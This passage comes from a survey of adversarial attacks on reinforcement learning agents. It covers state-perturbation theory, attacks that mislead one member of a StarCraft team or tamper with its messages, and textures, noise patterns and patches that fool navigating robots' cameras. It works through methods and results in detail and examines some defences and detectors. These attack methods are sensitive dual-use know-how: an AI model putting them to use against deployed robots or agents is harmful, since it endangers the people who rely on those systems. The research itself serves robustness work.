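The figure of 0.8 also depends on knowing how likely each state is. Always taking action 1 is best in state 1 and worst in state 2, and always taking action 2 is the reverse. Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to show that an SA-MDP may have no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns 100 from each state, but the attacker can reduce this to 0. Choosing actions by coin toss earns 50 from every state, with or without an attack. A policy that always takes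 the same action still earns 100 from two of the states but 0 from the other. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), later work showed how to find a policy with the best expected return when the starting-state probabilities are known.

### Why this is not an ordinary POMDP

Russo and Proutiere say that an attack turns the victim's task into a POMDP, while Zhang and colleagues say that a POMDP can't describe the setting. Both are right, because the first claim assumes one fixed attack and the second assumes an attacker who chooses the attack to suit the victim's policy. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) connects the two views by fixing the attacker's rule, which reduces the victim's problem to a POMDP with observation probabilities given by that rule.

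In the two-state example, suppose the attacker always reports the wrong state and the victim knows it. The victim can reverse every report and earn 1. But if the attacker then learns this, it can report the true state, and the victim earns 0. In an ordinary POMDP, the observation probabilities $O$ do not change when the victim changes its policy. Here they depend on the attacker's policy, as *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), a study of victims that use their history, points out.

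This also limits what a belief can do for the victim. Suppose the victim assumes that its sensor is merely noisy and gives the wrong report 10% of the time. After a report of state 2, Bayes' rule gives

$$b(2)=\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx 0.69 .$$

The victim therefore takes action 2. After a report of state 1, it takes action 1 with even more confidence. It expects to earn 0.9 on average, but an attacker who always reverses the state leaves it with 0. The victim's arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong observation probabilities. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) also distinguishes a fixed observation function from an attack that can adapt to the victim's policy.

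An ordinary POMDP is a special case of the attacked problem in which the attacker has only one permitted report in each state. McMahan and colleagues use this special case to prove that computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations. No efficient method can therefore handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Attacks on actions and rewards are easier to defend against when the victim fully observes the task, because it can then compute its best defence in polynomial time.

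### When the view was already partial

In the SA-MDP, the victim would see the whole state if there were no attacker. A robot that sees only a 5 by 5 window is already uncertain about the rest of the state, and a false view adds to that uncertainty.

McMahan and colleagues cover this case by starting from a POMDP. Their four kinds of attack differ in what the attacker knows and in what its change affects:

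| Attack on | What the attacker knows by then | What changes for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | The world really changes, and the sensor reports on the changed world |
| Observation | $s, o$ | The view is false, but the world is as before |
| Action | $s, o, a$ | The world receives a different action from the one the victim chose |
| Reward | $s, o, a, r$ | The reward is false, but the next state is as before |

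For an observation attack, the permitted set becomes $B(s,o)$. This set can depend on the true state $s$ as well as the real observation $o$, so a false obstacle could be allowed in one place but not in another. The attacker picks $\tilde o$ from this set, and the victim chooses its action from $\pi(a\mid\tilde o)$. The attacker still needs to know $s$, but can no longer learn it just by reading the victim's input.

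The two-state example can show how much an attacker gains from seeing the true state. Suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, so a victim that trusts it earns 0.9 without an attack. An attacker who sees only the sensor's reading can reverse it, but this gives the victim the right answer whenever the sensor was wrong, so the victim still earns 0.1. An attacker who also sees the true state can report the wrong state every time and leave the victim with 0. The gap is small here because the sensor is accurate. If two states always produce the same reading, an attacker who sees only the reading cannot distinguish them at that step, and its own problem becomes a POMDP.

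When the victim has memory, McMahan and colleagues include that memory in the attacker's state, because the same false observation can produce different actions after different histories. Their method still finds the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the victim's policy, but only if the policy is written out as a table from histories to actions. Such a table becomes enormous for long histories.

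The experiments used a fully visible 10 by 10 grid, so the results don't measure the effect of a local view. The victim had 20 steps to reach a goal. It earned 1 point for each step there and lost 20 points whenever it entered a lava cell. The attacker could interfere only in two unguarded areas near opposite corners. Without an attack, the victim scored 3 points. Its score fell to −100 when the attacker altered what it saw, to 0 when the attacker moved it, and to −160 when the attacker replaced its actions. The victim kept entering lava when its observations were altered, but could walk straight out after being moved there. A victim that knew where attacks could happen took a route between the two areas and still scored 3.

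### How much reward an attack can take

Russo and Proutiere proved a limit on the loss that depends on how strongly the policy reacts to a false report. Let

$$\alpha=\max_s\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\big| ,$$

the most probability that the attacker can shift from some actions to others in any state. If a false report changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, it has shifted 0.1.

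Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest size of a reward, $V_{\max}$ the largest size of the policy's value without an attack, and $D$ the largest loss from any starting state. An action's immediate reward and discounted future together have a size of at most $R_{\max}+\gamma V_{\max}$. Shifting $\alpha$ of the probability in the first step therefore costs at most $2\alpha(R_{\max}+\gamma V_{\max})$, and the later steps cost at most $\gamma D$. This gives

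$$D\le 2\alpha(R_{\max}+\gamma V_{\max})+\gamma D .$$

Solving for $D$ and using $V_{\max}\le R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ leads to

$$D\le\frac{2R_{\max}\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

the form in which Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, presented the result at a conference.

With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $20{,}000\,\alpha$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim can earn at most 100 in total and so can't lose more than that. The bound is therefore useful only if $\alpha$ is below 0.005, meaning that every permitted report shifts less than half a percentage point of action probability in every state. If rewards can be as low as −1, the threshold is 0.01. DQN always takes its top-rated action, so $\alpha$ is 1 if any permitted report changes its action in any state. Zhang and colleagues derived a very similar bound, $19{,}802\,\alpha$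 for the same numbers, and used it to motivate a training penalty on changes in the policy's output.

Russo and Proutiere suggest that smooth policies, whose actions change only gradually with the input, should resist attacks better, and that this may be why DDPG did well. The bound can't confirm this because DDPG outputs one exact action, so even a tiny change in that action makes $\alpha$ equal to 1. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the action before measuring the change.

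A low $\alpha$ also doesn't make a policy good. In the two-state example, always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 both have $\alpha=0$ because neither policy uses the sensor. An attacker can't lower either policy's reward, but one earns 0.8 and the other 0.2.

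## 2020 to 2026: attacking one team member's local view

When a team shares one reward, misleading a single agent does harm only if its teammates cannot make up for its mistakes. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) believed that their paper, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, was the first to study attacks on such teams. They used a battle from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of exercises in the strategy game StarCraft II in which each unit acts on its own local observation. Each side had two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. The attacker altered one Stalker's input, a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1.

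The team had learned with QMIX, a centralised training method. Each agent has a recurrent network that estimates the value of its own actions. During training only, a mixing network combines the values of the agents' chosen actions with the full state to estimate the team's total reward.

### The obstacles and the two steps

Lin and colleagues named several reasons why the earlier attacks would not carry over:

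- The mixing network has learned from agents that take their highest-rated actions, so its estimates are poor when one agent misbehaves.
- The estimate involves operations such as taking a maximum, which are not differentiable. An attacker cannot simply follow a gradient from the team's reward back to the victim's input.
- An input of 96 numbers gives the attacker less to work with than a game screen.
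- A wrong action does not necessarily lower the team's reward.

They therefore split the attack in two. The attacker first learns which action by the victim would hurt the team most. The teammates' policies are fixed, so the attacker can treat them as part of the environment and train a policy, with parameters $\theta$, that chooses the victim's action $a^v_t$ to achieve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^v_t)\Big],$$

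where $R$ is the team's reward. This step needs no access to the weights of any network, but the attacker must be able to run the team, choose the victim's actions and record the reward.

In the second step, the attacker perturbs the victim's observation until the victim selects the target action. The attacker needs the victim's weights and current observation to do this. Lin and colleagues suggested that an attacker without the weights could estimate gradients from repeated queries or attack a copy of the network, but they did not test either idea.

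Changing one input at a time rarely worked. Increasing the input for the victim's own health, for example, raised the estimated value of every action. The attack therefore changes two inputs at once. For each pair, let $g_t$ be the sum of the target action's gradients with respect to the two inputs, and $g_o$ the same sum over all other actions. The pair's score is $-g_t\,g_o$ if the two have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. The attacker shifts the highest-scoring pair in the direction that favours the target action, then repeats. If this fails, the attacker starts again with a larger step size.

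Some harmful actions are hard to induce, so Lin and colleagues also trained a version of the attacker's policy with a penalty. The penalty grows with the gap between the victim's values for its preferred action and the target action.

### From 20 points to 9.4

To compare ways of choosing the harmful action, Lin and colleagues first let the attacker control the Stalker directly, for 500 games per method:

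| How the attacker chose the Stalker's action | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value according to the Stalker's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned from the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned, with the penalty | 9.35 | 0% |

When the attacker could change only the Stalker's observations, the full attack lowered the reward by 10.62 points, to about 9.4, and the team won none of 100 games. This was almost as damaging as direct control. The team still earned points because the reward also counts damage to enemies and enemies killed. (The abstract gives the win rate without an attack as 98.9%, not 99.8%.)

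The fall to 0% is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because the team already lost nearly every game when one Stalker acted at random. The sides are evenly matched, and the team has no units to spare. Learned harmful actions lowered the reward by only about 1.7 points more than random actions did.

The changes to the input were also fairly large, adding up to 8.33 on average, about as much as moving four of the 96 numbers from one end of their range to the other. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the team still won 81% to 83% of games against the learned attacks, but only 2% when the attacker aimed for the Stalker's own lowest-rated action. A learned target is therefore useful only if the attacker can reach it. Something besides the gap in value must also make a target hard to reach, because the lowest-rated action has the widest gap.

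In the training loss as Lin and colleagues write it, the attacker's network takes the victim's observation as input, not the state. In the earlier example of the hidden dead end, that observation would still not show which board the attacker faced, but the attacker would learn from the team's reward how much harm each action does on average.

### How one false view spreads

The victim's teammates still receive true observations. They see the victim's wrong action, or its consequences, and respond with policies they learned alongside a partner who behaved normally. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the teammates as becoming disoriented. In the StarCraft games, the attacked Stalker left its team at once and hid until the others were almost defeated, then walked toward the enemy and died. It sometimes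 drew teammates after it.

Losing the Stalker's firepower would hurt the team even if the others responded perfectly. A test by Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, helps separate this effect from that of the others responding badly. They disabled one randomly chosen unit on the same map, without tampering with any observations. A standard QMIX team won no games, while a team trained with disrupted teamwork won 81.7%. Four units can therefore usually win, and the standard team loses largely because the remaining four play badly without the fifth. This gives only a rough idea of what happened in the 2020 experiment, because the two teams were trained separately and the disabled unit was not always a Stalker.

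A false view can also do wider damage when all agents use the same network, because an input that fools one agent will fool every other agent that receives it with the same memory. Shared weights alone do not spread the error, since a teammate with a true view still acts correctly. Li and colleagues (2023) mention an earlier attack that computed perturbations for one victim and transferred them to the rest.

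Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that sharing weights among agents often lowered a team's performance, both with and without disturbances. They suggest that a shared policy is more vulnerable when other agents are under attack. But some of their teams controlled traffic lights or parts of a power grid, where each agent needed a different strategy, so a single network may have suited them poorly even without disturbances. In further tests on common benchmarks, sharing helped only on StarCraft tasks.

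### Choosing whom to attack

The 2020 attacker had one fixed victim. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker choose new victims at every step. Their attacker first learns a function $\tilde Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ that estimates the team's future reward from the full state and everyone's actions. It learns from games in which the agents sometimes act at random, so the estimates also cover mistakes. It then looks for the set of victims $M$ and the actions $a_M$ that minimise

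$$\tilde Q(s,a_M,a_{-M}),$$

where $a_{-M}$ are the actions that the other agents would take anyway. The search keeps 400 candidate combinations, mixes them to produce new ones, and retains those with lower estimated reward. It needs no gradient of the team's reward. Finally, one FGSM step, with a budget of 0.1 per input, pushes each victim toward its assigned action.

The table shows how many games QMIX teams won when FGSM attacked randomly chosen victims without a target action, and when the attacker chose both the victims and their actions:

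| Team | No attack | Random, one victim | Chosen, one victim | Random, two victims | Chosen, two victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines | 97% | 90% | 84% | 42% | 29% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97% | 65% | 52% | 13% | 10% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 90% | 65% | 32% | 13% | 0% |
| 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 90% | 61% | 35% | 6% | 6% |

Each figure comes from 32 games, so at win rates near 50% the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The advantage with one victim is clear for the team of 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots, but could be due to chance for the smallest team. The comparison also doesn't separate the gain from choosing the victim from the gain from choosing its action. The choice of victim may matter little among eight identical Marines. An older attack that learned harmful actions but picked victims at random did slightly better against that team, which still won 77% of its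 games.

An attacker that learned to output the false observations directly did little harm. Teams still won at least 84% of games with one victim and at least 74% with two. Learned attacks of this kind had outperformed gradient attacks in the 2019 experiments on single agents. Zhou and Liu think learning is too difficult in a team because there are so many possible combined observations. Splitting the problem, as Lin and colleagues had done, avoids this because the attacker only has to learn about actions.

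Zhou and Liu also tested whether the attacker needs its own estimate of the team's reward. When they replaced that estimate with QMIX's mixing network, the win rate with one victim stayed at 52% for the smallest team and rose from 32% to 48% for the team of 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots. When they replaced it with VDN, a training method that adds up the agents' values, the win rate rose from 52% to 87% for a VDN team on the smallest map. The first obstacle that Lin and colleagues named is therefore serious for VDN and less so for QMIX.

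The smallest team is the same one used in the 2020 experiment, but here it still won half its games. A budget of 0.1 for each of the 80 to 96 input numbers allows a total change of 8 to 9.6, close to the 2020 attack's average of 8.33. The 2020 attack did more harm, possibly because it concentrated the change on selected inputs or because it kept the same victim throughout the game. Huang and colleagues had also found concentrated changes most damaging on Atari.

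### One agent or the whole team

In 2025, Li and colleagues compared attacks on one agent with attacks on all agents, using 18 tasks in four settings: robot hands, groups of quadrotor drones, traffic lights and voltage control in a power grid. They generated false observations with random noise, gradient attacks with access to the victim's network, or learned attackers. Each method perturbed either every agent's observations with a budget of 0.1 or one agent's observations with a budget of 0.2.

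Policies that performed well under attacks on one agent did not reliably perform well under attacks on all agents, and vice versa. Li and colleagues call the two kinds of attack uncorrelated, but their statistical test supports a weaker claim, that the correlations differed with the number of agents attacked ($F(1,142)=4.36$, $p<0.05$). The attack on one agent also had twice the perturbation budget, which may explain some of the difference. Testing both is still worthwhile, since a team that copes with slight errors in every agent's observations may fail when one member is badly misled.

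Li and colleagues also measured whether teams recovered after an attack. They stopped the attack and started a new run from the state in which it had left the team. Under strong attacks, a team's ability to withstand the disturbance was only weakly related to its ability to recover from it. A team might keep working with slightly false inputs but fail to regroup after one member had wandered off, if it had never met such a situation in training.

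Performance without an attack predicted performance under mild attacks, but the link weakened as the damage increased. MAPPO and HAPPO, which use a centralised critic and adjust the probabilities of actions directly, handled false observations better. MADDPG, which adds noise to actions throughout training, handled altered actions better. Choosing the best training settings for each task improved robustness by 34.8% on average without any special defence, so a comparison between attacks can depend heavily on how well the victims were tuned.

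### False messages from teammates

In the earlier grid example, robot B could see that the obstacle in robot A's window was false but had no way to tell A. If the robots could exchange messages, A might discover the error. But those messages would become part of A's local view, and an attacker could alter them too.

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, studied an attacker who changes some of the messages that one victim receives. The attacker has full access to the agents' networks. For each message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, it adds up how strongly the attack's loss $L$ responds to each number $m_{ij,k}$ in the message:

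$$P(i,j)=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right| .$$

It selects the messages with the highest totals, picks the agent whose selected messages have the largest combined total, and attacks only when that total exceeds a threshold. Standen and colleagues also tried two new losses. One aims for the action that the victim rates worst. The other favours each action in proportion to how far the victim rates it below the best action, which reduces the potential harm but makes success more likely.

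They tested the attack in 30 scenarios drawn from navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks. In some, agents sent each other their complete observations, and in others they learned what to send using a method called RIAL. The new attack had the greatest impact in half the scenarios, where it beat the baseline attacks by 42% on average. It generally did better against teams that shared complete observations. Selecting messages by $P$ was at least as effective as selecting them at random in almost all scenarios.

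Some teams did better under attack than without one. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams were less well trained than assumed. An attack that steers a victim toward its lowest-rated action relies on that rating being correct, but a poorly trained victim may give a good action a low rating.

Full sharing can also give an attacker more inputs to change. If all four robots on the grid sent each other their windows, A would receive 300 numbers, 225 of them from teammates. In the linear model used earlier to compare Atari with the grid, an attacker who controlled all the messages could shift a score by $225\,\epsilon/\sqrt{300}\approx 13\,\epsilon$, compared with $8.7\,\epsilon$ for an attacker who controlled A's entire window when there are no messages. Controlling only one message would allow a shift of $4.3\,\epsilon$. The model leaves out A's ability to check messages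 against one another, which is the main way sharing could protect it.

### Cutting the team in two

Where the earlier attacks look for one agent's worst action, the attack by Lee and colleagues targets the coordination between agents. It divides the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and tries to reduce the influence of one on the other. Lee and colleagues measure influence by mutual information, $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, which is how much learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ when $Z$ is already known. The influence of the second group has two parts:

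$$I(o'_{G_1},a_{G_1};a_{G_2}\mid\tau)=I(o'_{G_1};a_{G_2}\mid a_{G_1},\tau)+I(a_{G_1};a_{G_2}\mid\tau).$$

Here $o'_{G_1}$ is what the first group observes next, $a_{G_1}$ and $a_{G_2}$ are the groups' actions, and $\tau$ is the team's history. The first term on the right measures how much the second group's actions affect what the first group sees. The second measures how strongly the groups' actions depend on each other.

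To reduce the first term, the attacker estimates in advance which inputs carry the most information about the other group's actions and sets them to zero. When the attack aimed to separate one Marine from seven others, these inputs were the ones describing the seven. In effect, the unit can no longer see its teammates. To reduce the second term, the attacker sometimes replaces a unit's action with the one least connected to what the other group is doing, usually a retreat. Attacks that instead looked for the lowest estimated value often made units move back and forth. Lee and colleagues attribute this to QMIX's unreliable value estimates for actions other than the best one, a problem close to the first obstacle from 2020.

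They also trained teams against this attack, with a new random division in each game. For a fixed attack, they proved that the team faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP with altered observations and transitions, so standard training methods still apply. The table gives average win rates over five training runs:

| Team | Standard QMIX, attacked | Best earlier robust method, attacked | Trained on this attack, attacked | Standard QMIX, one unit disabled | Trained on this attack, one unit disabled |
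|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 0% | 5.2% | 78.3% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 3 Stalkers | 6.2% | 39.2% | 91.7% | 5.2% | 93.5% |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 3.1% | 13.5% | 78.7% | 0% | 81.7% |
| 8 Marines | 7.3% | 15.6% | 88.4% | 13.3% | 87.0% |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 18.8% | 24.0% | 91.3% | 80.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 0% | 13.5% | 88.7% | 51.0% | 92.7% |

The low win rates under attack are due partly to replaced actions, not just to false observations. For the three smallest teams, the settings allow at most one unit in the first group, and the attacker replaces an attacked unit's actions at every step. This gives the attacker complete control of that unit, so blanking its view adds little.

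The trained teams also did better than standard teams against an attack they had not practised with. Under FGSM on a randomly chosen unit, which alters only observations, the trained teams won 87% to 98% of games and standard teams won 58% to 83%. Without an attack, the trained teams won at least 98%. In one battle, healthy units learned to replace weakened ones at the front. In another, injured units learned to follow the Medivac, which heals them, after the attack had driven it away.

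Teams trained directly on FGSM still did better against FGSM in five of the six battles, and teams trained against Wolfpack, an attack that alters the actions of several agents in turn, did better against Wolfpack in four. The guarantee for a fixed attack would no longer apply if an attacker changed its method after seeing the trained team.

Lee and colleagues found that blanking the inputs during training worked better than distorting them. The eight Marines had a win rate of 88.4% after training with blanked inputs, but only 38.5% after training with gradient perturbations on the same inputs. They describe this as a test with one unit disabled, although the 88.4% matches their result under the attack itself.

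### What the attacker knows

These attackers usually have more information than the agents they attack:

| Attack | What the attacker reads during play | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The victim's network and observation | Forcing a chosen action on the victim |
| Zhou and Liu | The full state, all observations and the agents' networks | Choosing the most damaging victims at each step |
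| Standen and colleagues | All agents' observations and networks | Choosing the most sensitive victim |
| Lee and colleagues | The state, the team's history and everyone's intended actions | Replacing actions to break coordination |

Zhou and Liu's results depend most clearly on seeing the state, because $\tilde Q$ takes it as an input. They did not test an attacker who had to infer the state from the victims' observations. Such an attacker would be less certain which agent mattered most, so Zhou and Liu's win rates may overstate what it could achieve. The 2020 attack needs no hidden information during play, but the attacker must first practise against the team and observe its reward.

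The blanking part of the attack by Lee and colleagues needs the least information during play. Once the attacker has estimated which inputs describe which teammates, it can block those inputs without reading the state or computing a gradient. Lee and colleagues don't report how much harm blanking does on its own, so it is unclear whether it would be enough to defeat a standard team.

In a 2023 paper, Li and colleagues consider most attacks on observations impractical because they require the victim's weights and complete control of its input. An attacker of a self-driving car, for instance, would have to obtain the car's network and change arbitrary camera pixels at every step. Li and colleagues instead place a hostile agent among the victims. This agent affects what the victims see only through its own visible actions.

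## 2020 to 2026: attacking cameras and range sensors that move with the robot

A robot's actions change what its camera shows next. Suppose a camera with a 90-degree field of view faces a half-metre-wide poster on a wall and produces images 224 pixels wide. The poster is 14 pixels wide in the image from 4 metres away and 56 pixels wide from 1 metre. If the robot turns by 30 degrees, the poster shifts about 65 pixels sideways, and a turn of more than 45 degrees puts most of it out of the frame. An attacker who computes a perturbation for one image therefore can't expect it to work on the next.

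An attacker with access to the camera feed could recompute the perturbation for every frame, as in the 2017 attacks. Without that access, the attacker has to prepare something in advance that works across many views, and can attach it to either the world or the sensor. On the grid, a false wall attached to the world stays in column 5 as robot A moves past it, while one attached to the sensor, written into a fixed entry of A's window, is always one cell to A's right.

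### Repainting objects along the route

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, chose the world. Their victims moved through simulated houses to answer questions about objects, such as the colour of a table. The camera image at step $t$ is

$$I_t=\mathcal R(x,c_t),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the program that draws the scene, $x$ describes the objects, and $c_t$ is the camera position and lighting at that step. The attacker changes $x$ once, before the run, and all later images follow from that choice. This gives the attacker much less control than in an SA-MDP, where it can pick a new false report at every step.

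Repainting a sofa technically changes the state, but in practice it works like an observation perturbation, because the agent can still walk wherever it could before and the correct answer stays the same.

The attack first uses gradients inside the victim's network to estimate how much each past view contributed to the correct answer, and keeps the three most important views. It then alters the surface textures of all the objects visible in them, at most about five or six. For object $m$ with texture $\phi_m$, it computes

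$$G_m=\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k\,\mathbb 1[m\text{ visible in view }k]\;\nabla_{\phi_m}P(y\mid \text{views}),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of view $k$ and $P(y\mid\text{views})$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$. Moving the texture against $G_m$ makes that answer less likely. An object that appears in two important views gets a texture that is a compromise between them. To cover other angles, Liu and colleagues also averaged over five camera positions, each one metre from the object. No pixel in the rendered image could change by more than 32 of its 255 levels, a budget of about 0.125.

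Agents that started 10, 30 or 50 steps from the target normally answered 50%, 44% and 40% of questions correctly. Under attack, they answered 6%, 4% and 3% correctly. Two older attacks, designed for a single static scene, reduced accuracy to 13–17%, so most of the drop in accuracy did not depend on using several views.

The difference was clearer in navigation, where the attacker tried to make the agent stop too early. Agents that started 50 steps away normally covered 1.86 of a starting distance of 5.68, but with repainted objects they covered only 0.10. The static attacks barely changed the distance covered. When agents started 10 steps away, none of the attacks had much effect on where they stopped.

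The most useful evidence about moving viewpoints is a test in which Liu and colleagues reused the same textures but started the agents in other rooms. The agents' accuracy was 7% to 8%, only slightly higher than the 4% to 6% on the original routes. The textures were less effective when a different program rendered the scene, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to image compression and small differences in rendering. A real house filmed with a real camera would probably differ more, but they tested the attack only in simulation. Training on altered textures raised accuracy under attack from 6% to only 24% on a small set of 110 questions.

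### One noise pattern for the whole run

Alternatively, the attacker can add a single perturbation to every frame. An earlier study had found one that worked throughout Space Invaders. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed such patterns from one recorded game. Their method goes through the recorded inputs, and whenever the current pattern fails to change the victim's action, it adds the smallest extra change that succeeds and trims the pattern to the budget. It continues until the pattern works on 95% of the recording.

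An attacker who uses a stored pattern doesn't need to read the victim's input during play, which is a better argument for the method than its speed. In Pong, adding a stored pattern took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds to compute an FGSM perturbation. Tekgul and Marchal class FGSM as too slow for real time because the victim needs only 0.4 milliseconds to choose an action. But the game leaves 67 milliseconds between decisions, so an attacker who could delay a frame slightly would have plenty of time to use FGSM.

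At a budget of 0.01, the stored patterns cut a DQN player's Pong score from a perfect 21 to about −20. A defence called Visual Foresight predicts each frame from earlier frames and actions, and uses the prediction when it detects possible tampering. It restored the full score against FGSM, but raised the score only to 0.4 against a stored pattern that was identical on every frame. The defence may have failed because the earlier frames contained the same pattern. A policy trained to react less to perturbations kept its full score at a budget of 0.01 but lost nearly every point at 0.02.

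Tekgul and Marchal had more success with a detector that uses the agent's actions instead of the images. It records how often each action follows another in normal play and raises an alarm when the current game differs too much from that record. It caught every attack in Pong but did less well in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before there were enough actions to compare. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker who perturbs fewer frames could evade it.

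In the Atari game Pong, the top of the screen always shows the same wall, but the top of a robot's camera image changes as the robot moves and may show a ceiling, a lamp or a door. In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023) tested fixed patterns on robots that moved through simulated buildings toward a given point. The robots had either a colour camera or a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever appears at each pixel.

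Let $J(\delta)$ be the reward the robot can expect when the pattern $\delta$ is in every frame. Ying and colleagues proved that its gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta J=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[Q_\delta(s,a)\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\big],$$

where $Q_\delta(s,a)$ is the future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, with the pattern still in place. The average runs over the states that the robot visits while under attack. A plain universal perturbation ignores both of these points. It uses images from the robot's normal route, although a pattern that works soon sends the robot elsewhere, and it gives every frame equal weight, although some wrong turns cost more than others.

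Their attack therefore runs the robot with the current pattern, adjusts the pattern using the observed rewards, and repeats. A second version needs to know only whether the robot reached its goal. It learns only from successful runs, so it stops improving if the robot never succeeds. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal, for patterns computed from five practice runs in total:

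| Camera | Set of buildings | No attack | Plain universal pattern | Pattern learned from rewards | Pattern learned from goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Habitat-test | 52% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
| Colour | Gibson | 83% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Colour | Matterport3D | 51% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Depth | Habitat-test | 93% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Depth | Gibson | 92% | 44% | 9% | 5% |
| Depth | Matterport3D | 80% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

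A plain pattern was enough to defeat the robots with colour cameras. Accounting for the robot's movements made a large difference in only one row of the results, for depth cameras in the Gibson buildings. It also helped in the Habitat-test buildings once the attacker had 15 practice runs: the reward version cut success to 16%, while the plain pattern left it at 49%. Ying and colleagues did not compare these patterns with a fixed pattern of random noise, so some of the damage may come from the amount of noise rather than its design.

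All of these patterns alter pixels inside the robot. Ying and colleagues suggest that a sticker on the sensor could have the same effect, and the survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) lists the attack as physical. But a sticker that close to a lens would be badly out of focus, and it's hard to see how a sticker could add a chosen amount to each distance that a depth camera measures. Until someone tests the sticker version, the results apply to an attacker who has broken into the camera feed. Such an attacker could often do more harm than a fixed pattern would, for instance by sending false views that are consistent with the world's dynamics.

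### A patch that works from many sides

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) also doubted that attackers could control a robot's camera, and considered repainting whole objects too costly. They designed a partly transparent patch to stick on the object the robot is looking for. The robot uses a separate network to detect objects in its images, and the patch is meant to make that network miss the target.

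To find a patch that works from many sides, Chen and colleagues placed simulated cameras in circles of different sizes around the object and kept the positions from which the network detected the object. They used PGD to adjust the patch's colours so that detection got worse across all these views at once. In a second stage, they adjusted the patch's transparency to make it less noticeable to people.

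The network missed one unpatched television from 19% of the viewpoints around it. A patch designed from a single view raised the miss rate to 74%, a patch designed from 20 views raised it to 89%, and adjusting the transparency brought it to 98%. Chen and colleagues say they tested on 100 viewpoints not used to design the patches, but the exact rates, such as 98.35% and 19.01%, are all multiples of 1/121, so they probably include the design viewpoints as well.

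The effect on navigation was much smaller. This table gives the share of runs in which the robot found its target. The repainted objects follow the approach of Liu and colleagues:

| Target | No attack | Repainted object | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Plant | 94% | 38% | 63% |
| Bed | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Chair | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Toilet | 81% | 75% | 56% |

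The patch lowered success by 22 percentage points on average. The robot still found the television in 60% of runs, although the network missed it from almost every viewpoint. Much of this is probably because the robot keeps moving, which gives it many chances to detect the television, and it may need only a few good views. If each view independently had a 1.65% chance of revealing the television, the robot would detect it at least once in 39% of runs with 30 views and 81% of runs with 100. These figures are rough because neighbouring views are not independent, but they show why an attack on a moving camera has to succeed far more consistently than an attack on a single photograph.

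The success rates are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe 100 test runs, but every figure for the plant is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 runs for that object. With 16 runs, the standard error is around 12 percentage points. The attacker also had full access to the detection network, and Chen and colleagues did not print a patch. The navigation simulator could not render transparent materials, so the patch was more visible there than intended.

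Wang and colleagues say that research on attacks against navigating robots is still limited, and that most defences against patches are designed for images in general. These defences treat each image separately, so they don't use the robot's ability to look again from another angle.

### False and missing laser returns

Some evidence on attacks against laser range sensors comes from real hardware. A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses in many directions and measures how long their reflections take to return. Each reflection gives one point with a position and an intensity, and together the points form a point cloud of the surroundings (*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2020).

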